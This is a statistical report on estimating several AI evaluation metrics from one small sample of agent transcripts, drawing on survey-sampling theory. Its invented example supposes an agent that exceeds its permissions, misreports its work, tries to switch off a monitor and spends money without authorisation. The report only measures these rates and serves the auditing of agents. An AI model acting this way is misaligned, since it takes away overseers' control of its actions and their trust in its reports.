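# Estimating many model metrics from one small test sample

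## What is estimated, and what it means for an estimate to be valid

Evaluators test an AI model by running it on a set of cases, turning each result into a number and reporting the average. They often want several averages from the same cases, such as the rates of different harmful behaviours or the scores for different groups of users. When checking each case carefully is expensive or slow, they check only some of the cases and estimate the averages from those. Survey statisticians have worked on the same problem for households and firms since the 1930s, and much of their theory applies here.

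Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 transcripts of an AI agent. Each one contains a user's request, the model's messages, the commands it ran and the results. A trained reader needs half an hour to judge a transcript properly, and the budget covers 400 of them. The laboratory wants to estimate five numbers from those 400: how often the agent acted beyond its permissions, how often it misreported its work, how often it tried to switch off a monitor, what share of transcripts reach 7 or more on a ten-point severity scale, and how often the agent misreported its work when the user did not write in English.

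The case is invented, but it is typical. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues for reading transcripts because only they show how an agent achieved its benchmark score. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a practical guide, recommends sampling because nobody can read every transcript in a large set.

### Items, scoring rules and metrics

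Each transcript here is an *item*, the unit of a test. In other evaluations the item is a prompt or a task. The 10,000 transcripts together form the *test bank*, the finite collection from which the sample comes. A *scoring rule* assigns a number to each item's result, such as 1 if the agent tried to switch off a monitor and 0 if it didn't. A *metric* is the average or total of one scoring rule. These definitions also cover metrics for user groups. For the fifth number, the rule assigns 1 when the user wrote in another language and the agent misreported, and 0 otherwise. The laboratory then divides the total by the number of users who wrote in another language, which it already knows.

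Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, describe every AI evaluation as a table with a row for each system, a column for each item and a score in each cell. The laboratory has only one system, so its table instead has a row for each of 10,000 transcripts and a column for each of five scoring rules. Nearly every cell is empty until a reader scores that transcript under that rule.

In this report, the scoring rules are given, and an estimate is valid if it is right on average and its error is stated accurately. Truong and Koyejo also devote a chapter to validity in the psychologist's sense, which is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. That is a separate, hard problem.

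### Dividing by the chance of selection

Let $g_i$ be the score of item $i$ under some rule $g$, and let $T_g=\sum_i g_i$ be the total over the bank. A random procedure picks the sample. Write $a_i=1$ if item $i$ enters it and $a_i=0$ if not, and write $\pi_i$ for the *inclusion probability*, the chance that $a_i=1$. The *inverse-probability estimate* divides each sampled score by its inclusion probability before adding up:

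$$\hat T_g=\sum_i \frac{a_i\,g_i}{\pi_i}$$

$$\mathbb E[\hat T_g]=\sum_i \frac{\mathbb E[a_i]\,g_i}{\pi_i}=\sum_i \frac{\pi_i\,g_i}{\pi_i}=T_g$$

So the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is correct on average over repeated draws of the sample. Dividing by 10,000 turns the total into a rate. Statisticians usually name the estimator after Horvitz and Thompson, who published it in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (1952), though *Probability Sampling Designs* (2016) also credits Narain, who published it a year earlier. The proof with the 0-or-1 variable $a_i$ follows the notation of *Enhanced Cube Implementation For Highly Stratified Population* (2021).

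The second line does not hold if some $\pi_i$ is zero, because that item never enters the sum. *Probability Sampling Designs* therefore requires a positive inclusion probability for every item. Cohen (2015), in *Multi-Objective Weighted Sampling*, requires it only for items with a non-zero score, so an evaluator can leave out items whose scores are known in advance to be zero. For example, the laboratory can skip every English transcript when it estimates the fifth number, but it cannot skip transcripts that merely look harmless, because their scores may not be zero.

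*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) uses these weights in its audit of 84 outputs from the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Reviewers read all 23 outputs that an automatic matcher had flagged or that overlapped most with the reference text, and a random 20 of the remaining 61. Each of those 20 had an inclusion probability of 0.328, so it counted as 3.05 outputs. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that eight of the 23 were real problems and the random 20 were clean. The unweighted rate would be 8 in 43, or 19%, while the weighted estimate would be 8 in 84, or just under 10%. The unweighted rate is about twice as high because the reviewers read all of the outputs where they most expected problems but only a third of the rest.

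*Seven simple steps* suggests looking closely at extreme scores, runs that barely passed, and runs that ended suspiciously early. This is a good way to find problems, but a reader who picks such transcripts by hand has no inclusion probabilities to divide by, and so can't turn the findings into a rate. Estimating a rate requires giving each kind of transcript a known chance of selection, which can be higher for the suspicious ones but must be above zero for the rest.

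Nothing in the two lines ties $\pi_i$ to the rule $g$. One sample of 400 transcripts gives an unbiased estimate of all five metrics.

Unbiasedness is a weak promise, though. If each item enters the sample independently, the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat T_g)=\sum_i g_i^2\,\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}$$

and an item with a high score and a small inclusion probability can dominate the sum. Take a rule under which a single transcript in the bank scores 1, and give every transcript the same chance, 400 in 10,000. The estimated total is 25 with probability 4% and 0 otherwise. The average is 1, as it should be, and every individual answer is useless. The natural yardstick is the *relative error*, or coefficient of variation: the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value. In this example it is 490%.

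Estimating the error without bias requires a further condition. According to *Probability Sampling Designs*, the usual variance estimates are unbiased only if every pair of items has some chance of being sampled together. If a laboratory starts at a random point and takes every 25th transcript, each transcript has the right inclusion probability, so the laboratory's estimate is unbiased. But neighbouring transcripts are never sampled together, so the sample gives no unbiased estimate of the error.

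### The bank and the population behind it

The laboratory may care about these 10,000 transcripts themselves, perhaps because they are the full record of a pilot and someone has to account for what happened in it. Or it may care about the agent's future work, of which the transcripts are only a sample. The *population* is the wider distribution of cases that a test bank represents.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) base their method on this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST. They call performance on the fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy, and performance across the broader universe of similar questions generalized accuracy. In NIST's announcement, *New Report*, the intervals for generalized accuracy on a science benchmark are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they allow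 for the choice of questions. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. So whether one model has outperformed another can depend on which quantity the evaluator means, and NIST observes that evaluators may not specify this.

Suppose the laboratory somehow scored all 10,000 transcripts and found ten attempts to switch off a monitor. The rate in the bank is then exactly 1 in 1,000. There is no sampling error left, because nothing was left to chance. As an estimate of the rate in the population, the same figure has a standard error of

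$$\sqrt{\frac{0.001\times 0.999}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.00032,$$

which is a relative error of 32%. More careful reading cannot reduce it. Only more transcripts can.

To get even 32%, we have to assume that the transcripts are independent draws. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) first treats questions as independent draws from an unseen, infinite "super-population", then considers questions that come in related groups. On two popular benchmarks, standard errors that account for the grouping can be more than three times as large as the naive ones. Ten thousand transcripts from a few hundred users would also be grouped, so their naive standard errors would be too small as well.

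The usual formulas overstate the margin of error when the target is a finite bank of items. *MAPS* (2025), a multilingual benchmark for agents, reports a manual audit of 2,000 items, about a quarter of the whole, and gives a worst-case 95% margin of 2.2 percentage points for any proportion. That margin assumes draws from an infinite population. Because the audit covered about a quarter of a finite bank, the margin shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-0.25}$, to about 1.9 points. Margins for individual languages are wider, with a worst case of 6.9 points for a language with 200 audited items, so the accuracy of the overall figure is a poor guide to the accuracy of the figure for one group of users.

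When the laboratory estimates the population rate from reading 400 transcripts, the 400 may misrepresent the bank, and the bank may misrepresent the population. The variance of the estimate is the sum of the variances from these two errors.

### Running the model and judging the output

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) describe an evaluation in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* as a chain of three steps. An item is drawn from a distribution, the model produces a raw output, and a judge assigns a score based on the item and the output. Running the model and judging the output each cost money, and the two costs can differ greatly.

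The laboratory has already paid to run the agent, but it is short of readers. A cheap program can look through all 10,000 outputs and direct the readers to the informative ones. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) and *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) both study this arrangement, with human labels as the scarce resource. Using one sample for many metrics also saves reading time. Most of the half hour goes into understanding the transcript, and a reader who has understood it can probably apply five scoring rules in little more time than one. Drawing a separate sample for each metric would lose this saving.

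In other cases, generating an output takes much longer than checking it. An agent task may take hours of computing, while a script checks the result in a second. Because there are no outputs to search yet, the evaluator can only use the prompts to decide what to generate, or intervene while the model is still writing. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to intervene during writing. The method pauses many partial responses at checkpoints, groups them by how likely each looks to end in an unsafe output, copies responses from groups with few members and removes some from crowded groups. Each response carries a weight that keeps the final estimate unbiased. The method can save a great deal of generation, but it can't help the laboratory with its recorded transcripts, because those outputs have already been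 generated.

### Why plain random sampling fails for rare behaviour

The obvious design is to draw 400 transcripts at random, each with the same inclusion probability of 4%. For common behaviours this is fine. For rare ones it is hopeless, and the arithmetic is short. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, a text for engineers who estimate the failure rates of bridges and aircraft, give the relative error $\delta$ of a rate $p$ from $n$ independent draws:

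$$\delta=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{1-p}{p\,\delta^2}.$$

A relative error of 10% requires $n=100$ independent items when $p=0.5$ and 99,900 when $p=0.001$. When $p$ is small, the relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of positives in the sample, so an error of 10% requires about a hundred positives. Liu and colleagues estimate that direct sampling needs around a million responses for an event with probability $10^{-5}$. That would yield about ten positives and a relative error near 32%, so reaching 10% would take ten million responses.

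The laboratory's random sample of 400 transcripts contains, on average, 0.4 of the bank's ten attempts to switch off a monitor. About two times in three, the sample contains none and the estimate is zero. Otherwise the estimate is at least 1 in 400, which is two and a half times the true rate. The estimate is therefore never within a factor of two of the true rate, even though it is unbiased. To estimate the rate in the bank to within 10%, readers would have to judge about 9,090 of the 10,000 transcripts. Even judging all 10,000 would not be enough to estimate the rate in the population that precisely.

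Unequal inclusion probabilities can reduce the error, but it may still be large. Suppose an inexpensive program flags 300 transcripts, including nine of the ten attempts. Readers judge all 300, plus a random 100 of the other 9,700. The nine are then counted without sampling error. The tenth has about a 1% chance of selection and counts as 97 if selected, so this one transcript leaves a relative error of 98% on the total, compared with 155% for a plain random sample of 400 transcripts. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar problem in practice. Its reviewers aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and ended up with wide intervals for how many violations their scanner caught.

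### Many scoring rules, and repeated use

The same design also makes estimates of the other metrics less precise. Suppose the agent misreports its work in 5% of transcripts, and the program's flags are unrelated to misreporting. The relative error for that rate is about 21% with 400 random transcripts, but about 42% with the 300 flagged and 100 unflagged ones, because nearly all the evidence about misreporting then comes from 100 transcripts. Cohen notes that a sample designed for one scoring rule generally still gives estimates for another, but their quality falls quickly as the two rules diverge.

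Whether one small sample can estimate many metrics, each to a stated accuracy, and how much larger it must be than a sample for one metric, depends partly on whether the accuracy guarantee applies to each metric separately or to all of them at once. The increase can't always be small. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of tests may have to grow in proportion to the number of environments (their word for the different distributions on which a model must perform) when those environments have no items in common. Any reduction in the number of tests has to come from items that are informative about several metrics.

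The proof of unbiasedness treats the scores $g_i$ as fixed and the $a_i$ as random. This is reasonable if the laboratory settled its scoring rules and froze its model before drawing the sample. It is not reasonable under *adaptive testing*, where developers change the model after seeing the results and run it on the same test items again, or where someone invents a new metric because of a pattern in the sample. The scores then depend on which items are in the sample, so we can no longer replace $\mathbb E[a_i g_i]$ with $\pi_i g_i$. A sample that gave unbiased estimates for many metrics when it was drawn may no longer do so after a year of such use.

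## One sample built for several scoring rules

The laboratory's design with 300 flagged transcripts improved its estimate of one metric and worsened its estimate of another. A design that estimates both well gives each item the highest inclusion probability that any of the scoring rules would need by itself. Cohen calls this a *multi-objective sample*. The sample is smaller when the rules need high probabilities for the same items.

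### Sampling for one rule

Take a scoring rule $f$ with non-negative scores $f_i$ and total $T_f$. *Probability-proportional-to-size sampling* includes each item independently with probability

$$\pi_i=\min\left\{1,\;k\,\frac{f_i}{T_f}\right\}.$$

The number $k$ sets the sample size. If no probability is capped at 1, the probabilities add up to $k$, so $k$ is the expected number of items. The formula uses the scores, which aren't known until someone has read the items, so in practice an evaluator has to use predictions instead. For now, suppose the scores are known.

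The probabilities are proportional to the scores so that every sampled item whose probability is below the ceiling adds the same amount, $f_i/\pi_i = T_f/k$, to the estimate. No single item can dominate, and the estimate is off only when the sample contains more or fewer items than expected.

The error bound follows from the variance formula for independent inclusion. Let a *segment* be any subset of the items, such as the transcripts where the user did not write in English, and let $q$ be its share of $T_f$. An item at the ceiling adds nothing to the variance. Any other item adds at most $f_i^2/\pi_i=f_iT_f/k$. Over the segment these terms come to at most $qT_f^2/k$, and dividing by the square of the segment's total, $q^2T_f^2$, gives

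$$\text{relative error}\le\frac{1}{\sqrt{qk}}.$$

For the whole bank $q=1$, so a relative error of 10% needs $k=100$, however rare the behaviour. Plain random sampling needed 99,900 items for a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of them scored zero. This design never selects items that score zero. Small segments still need large samples. A segment that holds 5% of the total needs $k=2{,}000$ for the same relative error.

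Large errors are also unlikely. Cohen shows that the chance of an error larger than a fraction $\delta\le1$ of the true value is at most $2\exp(-qk\delta^2/3)$. With $qk=100$, the chance of an error larger than half the true value is below 1 in 2,000.

### Estimating a different rule from the same sample

Now suppose the evaluator designed the sample for $f$ and wants the total of another rule $g$. The estimate is unbiased as long as $f_i$ is positive wherever $g_i$ is. Its accuracy depends on how far the two rules are from being proportional, which Cohen measures by their *disparity*:

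$$\rho(f,g)=\max_i\frac{f_i}{g_i}\;\cdot\;\max_i\frac{g_i}{f_i}.$$

The disparity is 1 if $g$ is a multiple of $f$, and greater than 1 otherwise. For a segment with share $q$ of $T_g$, the bound becomes

$$\text{relative error}\le\sqrt{\frac{\rho(f,g)}{qk}}.$$

The proof takes the same steps as before. An item now adds at most $g_i^2T_f/(kf_i)$ to the variance, which is at most $g_i\,(T_f/k)\max_j(g_j/f_j)$. Summing over the segment and dividing by $q^2T_g^2$ gives $\max_j(g_j/f_j)\cdot(T_f/T_g)/(qk)$, and $T_f/T_g$ is at most $\max_j(f_j/g_j)$. With a disparity of 4, the evaluator therefore needs four times the $k$ for the same guarantee.

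Cohen gives an example with ten items, whose values are 220, 100, 23, 19, 7, 5, 5, 3, 2 and 1. The *sum* rule scores each item by its value. The *threshold* rule gives 1 to items with a value of 10 or more and 0 to the rest. The *cap* rule gives the value or 5, whichever is smaller. All three use $k=3$.

Suppose the evaluator samples for the cap rule and then estimates the sum. The largest item scores 220 under the sum and 5 under the cap, a ratio of 44, while the smallest items score the same under both. The disparity is therefore 44, which bounds the relative error at 383%. Calculating the variance exactly gives a relative error of 83%. This is far below the bound but still much worse than the 26% from a sample designed for the sum.

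The disparity is infinite when one rule gives an item zero and the other doesn't, as happens with the sum and threshold rules. A sample built for the sum still gives an unbiased estimate of the threshold count, but with a relative error of 81%, compared with 29% for a sample built for the threshold rule. A sample built for the threshold rule can never contain the six items with values below 10, so its estimate of the sum averages 362 instead of the true 385, and increasing $k$ doesn't remove this bias.

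### One random number per item

An evaluator could avoid the problem by drawing a separate sample for each rule, but this is wasteful if the draws are independent. Suppose five rules each require an inclusion probability of 4% for every one of the laboratory's 10,000 transcripts. Five independent samples would together contain about 1,850 different transcripts, while a single sample of 400 would meet all five requirements.

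*Coordination* removes this waste. The evaluator draws one random number $u_i$, uniform between 0 and 1, for each item and uses it for all the rules. The sample for rule $f$ contains item $i$ if $u_i$ is at most the inclusion probability that $f$ assigns to the item. Each sample on its own has the same distribution as before, so it is as accurate. But rules with similar inclusion probabilities now select mostly the same items, and the five rules in the example select the same 400 or so.

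Cohen, Kaplan and Sen (2009), in *Coordinated Weighted Sampling*, prove that when each sample includes items independently of each other, linking the samples by using the same random number for an item in every sample gives the fewest distinct items on average. An item's chance of entering at least one sample can never be lower than its highest chance of entering any particular one, and a shared random number makes the two chances equal.

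Survey statisticians used this idea before it was applied to computer data. Cohen and colleagues note that statisticians had coordinated samples for almost four decades, sometimes making successive samples overlap to save work, and sometimes avoiding overlap so that the same people did not have to answer every survey. Statisticians call the shared numbers permanent random numbers.

*The Theory and Practice of Maximal Brewer Selection with Poisson PRN Sampling*, by Kott and Bailey, describes how the US National Agricultural Statistics Service samples farms for several crops. The agency gives each farm in Minnesota one permanent number and uses it to draw separate samples for potatoes, row crops such as corn, and small grains such as wheat. The June survey covers all three kinds of crop, so the agency contacts every farm in any of the samples. The September survey covers only small grains,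 so the agency can leave out farms that have never grown them. The agency prefers to contact the same farms throughout the year, and it uses the permanent numbers to do so. An evaluator who reports two metrics every month and five every quarter could give each transcript a permanent number in the same way, and the monthly sample would then be part of the quarterly one.

The 2009 work applied coordination to records with several numerical attributes, such as the bytes and packets of a network connection. In 2015, Cohen took the combined sample from that work and developed the general theory for families of rules, including how large the combined sample has to be.

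### The maximum rule

The combined sample contains every item that at least one of the coordinated samples contains. Item $i$ gets in if $u_i$ is at most one of the probabilities that the rules ask for, which is the same as being at most the largest of them. So its inclusion probability is

$$\pi_i=\min\left\{1,\;\max_{f}\;k_f\,\frac{f_i}{T_f}\right\},$$

where the maximum runs over all the rules in the family. Each rule can have its own $k_f$, so an evaluator can ask for high accuracy on one metric and settle for less on another. The separate samples have now done their work in the derivation. In practice the evaluator computes $\pi_i$ directly and draws one sample.

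To estimate any metric $g$, the evaluator uses every item in the combined sample, including those selected only because of another rule, and divides each score by the combined probability $\pi_i$. An item's contribution to the variance, $g_i^2(1-\pi_i)/\pi_i$, falls as $\pi_i$ rises, for any $g$. Raising an inclusion probability therefore never makes an estimate less accurate, provided the evaluator divides by the new probability and keeps the other items' probabilities unchanged. Since the combined sample gives every item at least the probability that each rule assigns it, it estimates each metric at least as accurately as that metric's own sample would. For the same reason, if the exact maximum is hard to compute, the evaluator can use any larger probability, though this adds a few more items to the sample.

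The proviso about the other items matters when the budget is fixed. Reading all 300 flagged transcripts left the laboratory fewer readings for the other 9,700, which doubled the error for misreporting. Under the maximum rule, the flagged transcripts keep their probability of 1 and the others return to the 4% probability they had in a plain random sample. The expected number of readings is $300+0.04\times9{,}700=688$. The relative error for misreporting returns to about 22%, and the error for attempts to switch off a monitor falls from 98% to 49%, because the one unflagged attempt is now four times as likely to enter the sample. Two separate samples of 400 would have required 800 readings and given less accurate estimates.

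Cohen and colleagues used network traffic and stock-market records to compare estimating each attribute from all the sampled items with the usual practice of using only the items in that attribute's own sample. Using all the items cut the variance to between 5% and 90% of its value under the usual practice, depending on the data, the attribute and the sample size.

### How much larger the combined sample is

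If all the rules use the same $k$, the expected size of the combined sample is at most $k$ times

$$h=\sum_i\max_f\frac{f_i}{T_f}.$$

This is the *overhead*, the factor by which the sample has to grow to serve the whole family. It lies between 1 and the number of rules. It is 1 if the rules are all multiples of one another, since they then all require the same probabilities. It equals the number of rules if no item has a positive score under more than one of them, since coordination saves nothing when the rules have no items to share.

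With user groups, the overhead can fall near either end of its range. Suppose the laboratory wants the overall rate of misreporting and the rate among users who did not write in English, and that 20% of the misreporting occurs in that group. Inside the group, the second rule gives the higher probabilities, which contribute 1 to the overhead. Outside it, only the first rule applies, and it contributes 0.8. The total is 1.8, so adding the second metric nearly doubles the required sample size. If the group accounted for 90% of the misreporting, the overhead would be only 1.1. With five non-overlapping language groups, each with its own guarantee, the overhead would be 5.

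The number of rules alone is a poor guide to the overhead. For example, a bank of 20 items has 184,756 possible sets of ten, and each set can define a rule that scores 1 inside the set and 0 outside. Each rule requires a probability of $k/10$ for the items in its set, so the maximum across rules is $k/10$ for every item and the overhead is 2.

The ten-item example lies between the extremes. These are the inclusion probabilities for $k=3$, rounded to two decimals:

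| Value of item | Sum | Threshold | Cap | Largest of the three |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 220 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 23 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 19 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
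| Expected size | 2.29 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.82 |

The last row adds the unrounded probabilities. The total expected size is 8.29 for separate samples and 4.82 for the combined sample, or 4.83 if one adds the rounded column. Cohen prints 4.68, which is the sum of the rounded column without the item whose value is 2, probably omitted by mistake. The overhead is 1.84, and multiplying it by 3 gives 5.53. The combined sample's expected size is smaller than that because the largest item would need a probability of 1.71, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

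The comparison with 8.29 slightly overstates the benefit of coordination, since that figure counts an item once for every sample that contains it. If the evaluator drew three independent samples and read each selected item only once, the expected number of readings would be 5.36, compared with 4.82 under coordination. The relative error is also lower than with separate samples, falling from 26% to 15% for the sum, from 29% to 24% for the threshold count and from 47% to 36% for the capped sum. All of these errors are well below the guaranteed bound of 58% for $k=3$.

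On real data, Cohen and colleagues divided the number of distinct items in the combined sample by the total size of the separate samples. The ratio was between 0.25 and 0.68 with coordination and between 0.4 and 1 without it. When they instead held the number of distinct items fixed and used all of them for every estimate, coordinated and independent samples had similar variances. Coordination still gives a stronger guarantee in that case, because a coordinated combined sample of a given size contains a larger sample for each rule.

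### Whether a smaller sample could do the same

Cohen shows that no design can give the same guarantees as the maximum rule with far fewer items, if those guarantees must hold for every segment.

The proof looks at a segment that consists of a single item. Let $q=f_i/T_f$ be the item's share of the total, and let $p$ be its inclusion probability under some other design. If the sample misses the item, it holds no evidence that the item's score is above zero. An unbiased estimate that is never negative must then be 0, since otherwise it would be too high on average in a bank where the score really was zero. If the sample contains the item, the best estimate is $f_i/p$. The relative error is therefore $\sqrt{1/p-1}$, and the guarantee requires this to be at most $1/\sqrt{qk}$. Rearranging gives

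$$p\;\ge\;\frac{qk}{qk+1}\;\ge\;\frac12\min\{1,qk\}.$$

So every item must have at least half the probability that the rule $f$ gives it. The same argument applies to each rule in the family, so any design with these guarantees needs at least half the expected size of the maximum-rule sample. When the probabilities are small, the minimum is close to what the maximum rule gives. For example, if the maximum rule gives an item 4%, such a design can't give it less than 3.8%.

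But nobody reports a metric for a single transcript, and an evaluator who cares only about totals over the whole bank can sometimes use a smaller sample. Kott and Bailey say that their method is the most efficient way to combine the separate samples, but that it doesn't necessarily give the smallest sample that meets a set of accuracy targets for totals.

The maximum rule can sample more items than the accuracy targets require. Suppose one scoring rule gives the same score to all $n$ items in a large bank, and another gives that score to half of them and zero to the rest. The maximum rule gives probability $2k/n$ to the shared half and $k/n$ to the other, for an expected sample size of $1.5k$. But the shared half now has twice the probability that the first scoring rule alone would give it, so the first metric is more accurate than it needs to be. The evaluator can lower the other half's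 probability to $\tfrac{2}{3}k/n$ and still meet both targets, with an expected sample size of $1.33k$. Doing so gives up the guarantee for segments in the other half.

Kott and Bailey cite a 1995 method by Sigman and Monsour for finding the smallest design of this kind. Kott and Bailey's agency kept the maximum rule because it is simple and lets the agency recombine the crop samples from one survey to the next. A laboratory has another reason to prefer the maximum rule, because the guarantee for segments covers user groups that nobody had listed when the sample was drawn, as long as nobody chose the group by looking at the sampled scores.

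### Other metrics that the sample covers

A multi-objective sample also covers many rules outside the family it was built for. Suppose the laboratory wants a harm index that gives one point for exceeding permissions, two for misreporting and ten for an attempt to switch off a monitor. In general, let $f=\sum_g\alpha_g\,g$, where the $g$ are rules in the family and the weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative. Then

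$$\frac{f_i}{T_f}=\sum_g\left(\frac{\alpha_gT_g}{\sum_{g'}\alpha_{g'}T_{g'}}\right)\frac{g_i}{T_g}.$$

The numbers in the large brackets are non-negative and add up to 1, so the left side is a weighted average of the terms $g_i/T_g$ and cannot exceed the largest of them. If every rule uses the same $k$, the index therefore never requires a higher inclusion probability than the sample already provides. Cohen proves this by adding the rules two at a time. The index needs no extra items, and the same is true of an index with any other non-negative weights. For the same reason, a sample that covers five separate language groups also covers the overall rate without extra items.

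Estimating the share of transcripts with at least one of the harmful behaviours doesn't require a larger sample either. The rule for this share gives each transcript the highest of its 0-or-1 scores under the separate rules. The total of these scores is at least as large as the total under any one rule, so dividing by it cannot raise the probability that a transcript needs.

The difference between two totals can have a much larger relative error than either total. Suppose one judge marks 1,000 transcripts as harmful and a second judge marks 999 of those. With $k=100$, the transcript on which they disagree has an inclusion probability of 10%. Each judge's total has a relative error of only about 9.5%, but the difference between the totals depends entirely on that one transcript and has a relative error of 300%. The proof for combinations fails here because one weight is negative, so the weighted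 sum is no longer an average and can be far larger than any of its parts. The share of transcripts in which two behaviours occur together can also have a large relative error, since two common behaviours may rarely occur together.

An evaluator can still estimate such quantities without bias and limit the absolute error. Cohen and colleagues estimate the total absolute difference between two attributes by subtracting the estimate for the item-by-item minimum from the estimate for the maximum. When each sampled item comes with both of its scores, the variance is no larger than that for the maximum alone. The resulting guarantee on relative error may be weak, however. In their stock-market data, the daily high prices on the first two trading days of October 2008 have a total maximum of about 187,000 and a total absolute difference of about 5,000, so the guarantee is about 37 times weaker for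 the difference than for the maximum.

If a difference is important, an evaluator can add it to the family before drawing the sample, as a rule that scores each item by $|f_i-g_i|$. The standard deviation of the estimated difference is then at most $\sum_i|f_i-g_i|/\sqrt{k}$. In the example of the two judges, the sample would always include the disputed transcript.

### Samples of a fixed size

All of these designs select each item independently, so the sample size varies from draw to draw. If the expected size is 400, the standard deviation is at most 20, which may be inconvenient for a laboratory that has paid for exactly 400 readings.

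*Bottom-k sampling* gives each rule a sample of exactly $k$ items. In one version, the evaluator divides each item's random number $u_i$ by its score $f_i$ and takes the $k$ items with the lowest results. Items with high scores are more likely to get low results, so the design still favours items that matter for the rule. The error bounds are almost the same, with $k-1$ in place of $k$. With several rules, the evaluator again shares the random numbers and takes every item that at least one rule selects. The combined sample still has a random size, from $k$ to $k$ times the number of rules. Cohen and colleagues suggest enlarging the separate samples together until the combined one fills the budget.

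For some families of scoring rules, a bottom-k sample is far larger than one drawn by independent inclusion. One example is a family with a rule for every possible half of a bank of 10,000 items, with $k=100$. Independent inclusion gives each item a 2% chance of selection, so the expected sample size is 200. Bottom-k sampling must include 100 items from every half in every draw, even from halves whose items mostly have high random numbers, and this takes 5,100 items. The independent sample is smaller because it includes 100 items from each half only on average, and in any given draw it includes none from some halves.

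A laboratory that wants a fixed sample size can avoid this by computing the combined probabilities before setting the number of items. Cohen points to VarOpt, which selects items dependently to keep the sample size constant while preserving each item's inclusion probability. Including one item slightly lowers the others' chances of inclusion, but the error bounds for independent inclusion still hold.

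## Samples that serve every threshold at once

The laboratory wants the share of transcripts that reach 7 or more on its severity scale. A reader of the results may prefer the share above 5 or above 9, or an average that gives extra weight to the worst cases. Each of these metrics applies a nondecreasing function to one number per item. There are infinitely many such functions, so it is impossible to list them all and take the maximum. Cohen proves that one sample can still cover them all, and that in a bank of $n$ items it is at most about $\ln n$ times as large as a sample for a single function.

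The method needs the number for every item before the draw. A metric that depended only on those numbers could be calculated without a sample, but metrics often also depend on something that only a reader can establish. Suppose the logs show how much money the agent spent in each transcript, and a reader has to work out whether the user had authorised it. The laboratory wants to know how often the agent spent more than 50 dollars without authorisation, and it may change that threshold later. The amounts determine the order of the transcripts. The unauthorised ones are a segment, so the error bounds cover them even though nobody knows which they are until the readers have finished.

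### Why an item's rank is enough

We number the items from highest value to lowest, so $w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots\ge w_n$. Let $f$ be any non-negative function that never decreases. The *base probability* required for item $i$ under $f$ is its share of the total $T_f$, $f(w_i)/T_f$, which is the inclusion probability for $k=1$.

The items ranked 1 to $i$ all have values of at least $w_i$, so each of them scores at least $f(w_i)$. The total $T_f$ is therefore at least $i\,f(w_i)$, and

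$$\frac{f(w_i)}{T_f}\;\le\;\frac1i .$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $f$. Whichever function a user chooses later, the item ranked $i$ never needs an inclusion probability above $k/i$.

If all the values are distinct, exactly $i$ items score 1 under the threshold rule at $w_i$, so each needs a base probability of exactly $1/i$. A higher threshold gives item $i$ a score of zero, and a lower one gives it a smaller share of the total because more items score 1. The threshold at an item's own value therefore requires the highest base probability for that item, so a sample that covers these $n$ thresholds covers the whole infinite family.

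Thresholds also generate every other function in the family. Let $v_1<v_2<\dots<v_m$ be the distinct values in the bank, and let $\mathrm{thr}_v(w)$ be 1 if $w\ge v$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$f(w)=f(v_1)\,\mathrm{thr}_{v_1}(w)+\sum_{j=2}^{m}\bigl[f(v_j)-f(v_{j-1})\bigr]\,\mathrm{thr}_{v_j}(w).$$

An item with value $v_3$ passes the first three thresholds, and the three terms add up to $f(v_3)$. For example, if the values are 1, 2 and 5, the square of $w$ is the first threshold plus 3 times the second plus 21 times the third. Since $f$ never decreases, the brackets are never negative, so $f$ is a combination of thresholds with non-negative weights. Like the harm index, it needs no extra items.

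### How many items it takes

Giving the item ranked $i$ the probability $\min\{1,k/i\}$ makes the expected sample size

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\Bigl\{1,\frac ki\Bigr\}=k+k\,(H_n-H_k)\approx k\,(1+\ln n-\ln k),$$

where $H_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$. For $k\ge3$ this is less than $k\ln n$, the simpler bound that Cohen gives.

For the laboratory's 10,000 transcripts and $k=100$, the sum is about 560, while $k\ln n$ is about 920. The sample always contains the top 100 transcripts, and it contains about 230 of the next 900 and 230 of the remaining 9,000. Doubling the bank adds only about 69 transcripts to the sample, and a bank of a million would need a sample of about 1,020.

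Suppose the agent lacked authorisation in 20% of transcripts, evenly spread over the amounts. With $k=100$, the guarantee for this segment is a relative error of at most 22% at every threshold. These are the errors for the number of unauthorised transcripts above a threshold, compared with those of a plain random sample of the same expected size:

| Transcripts above the threshold | Unauthorised among them | Error, sample by rank | Error, plain random sample |
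|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 20 | 0% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 14% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 16% | 9% |

Plain random sampling is better for the bank as a whole but nearly useless for the largest amounts. Sampling by rank does better than its guarantee, because most items above any threshold have higher sampling probabilities than that threshold requires.

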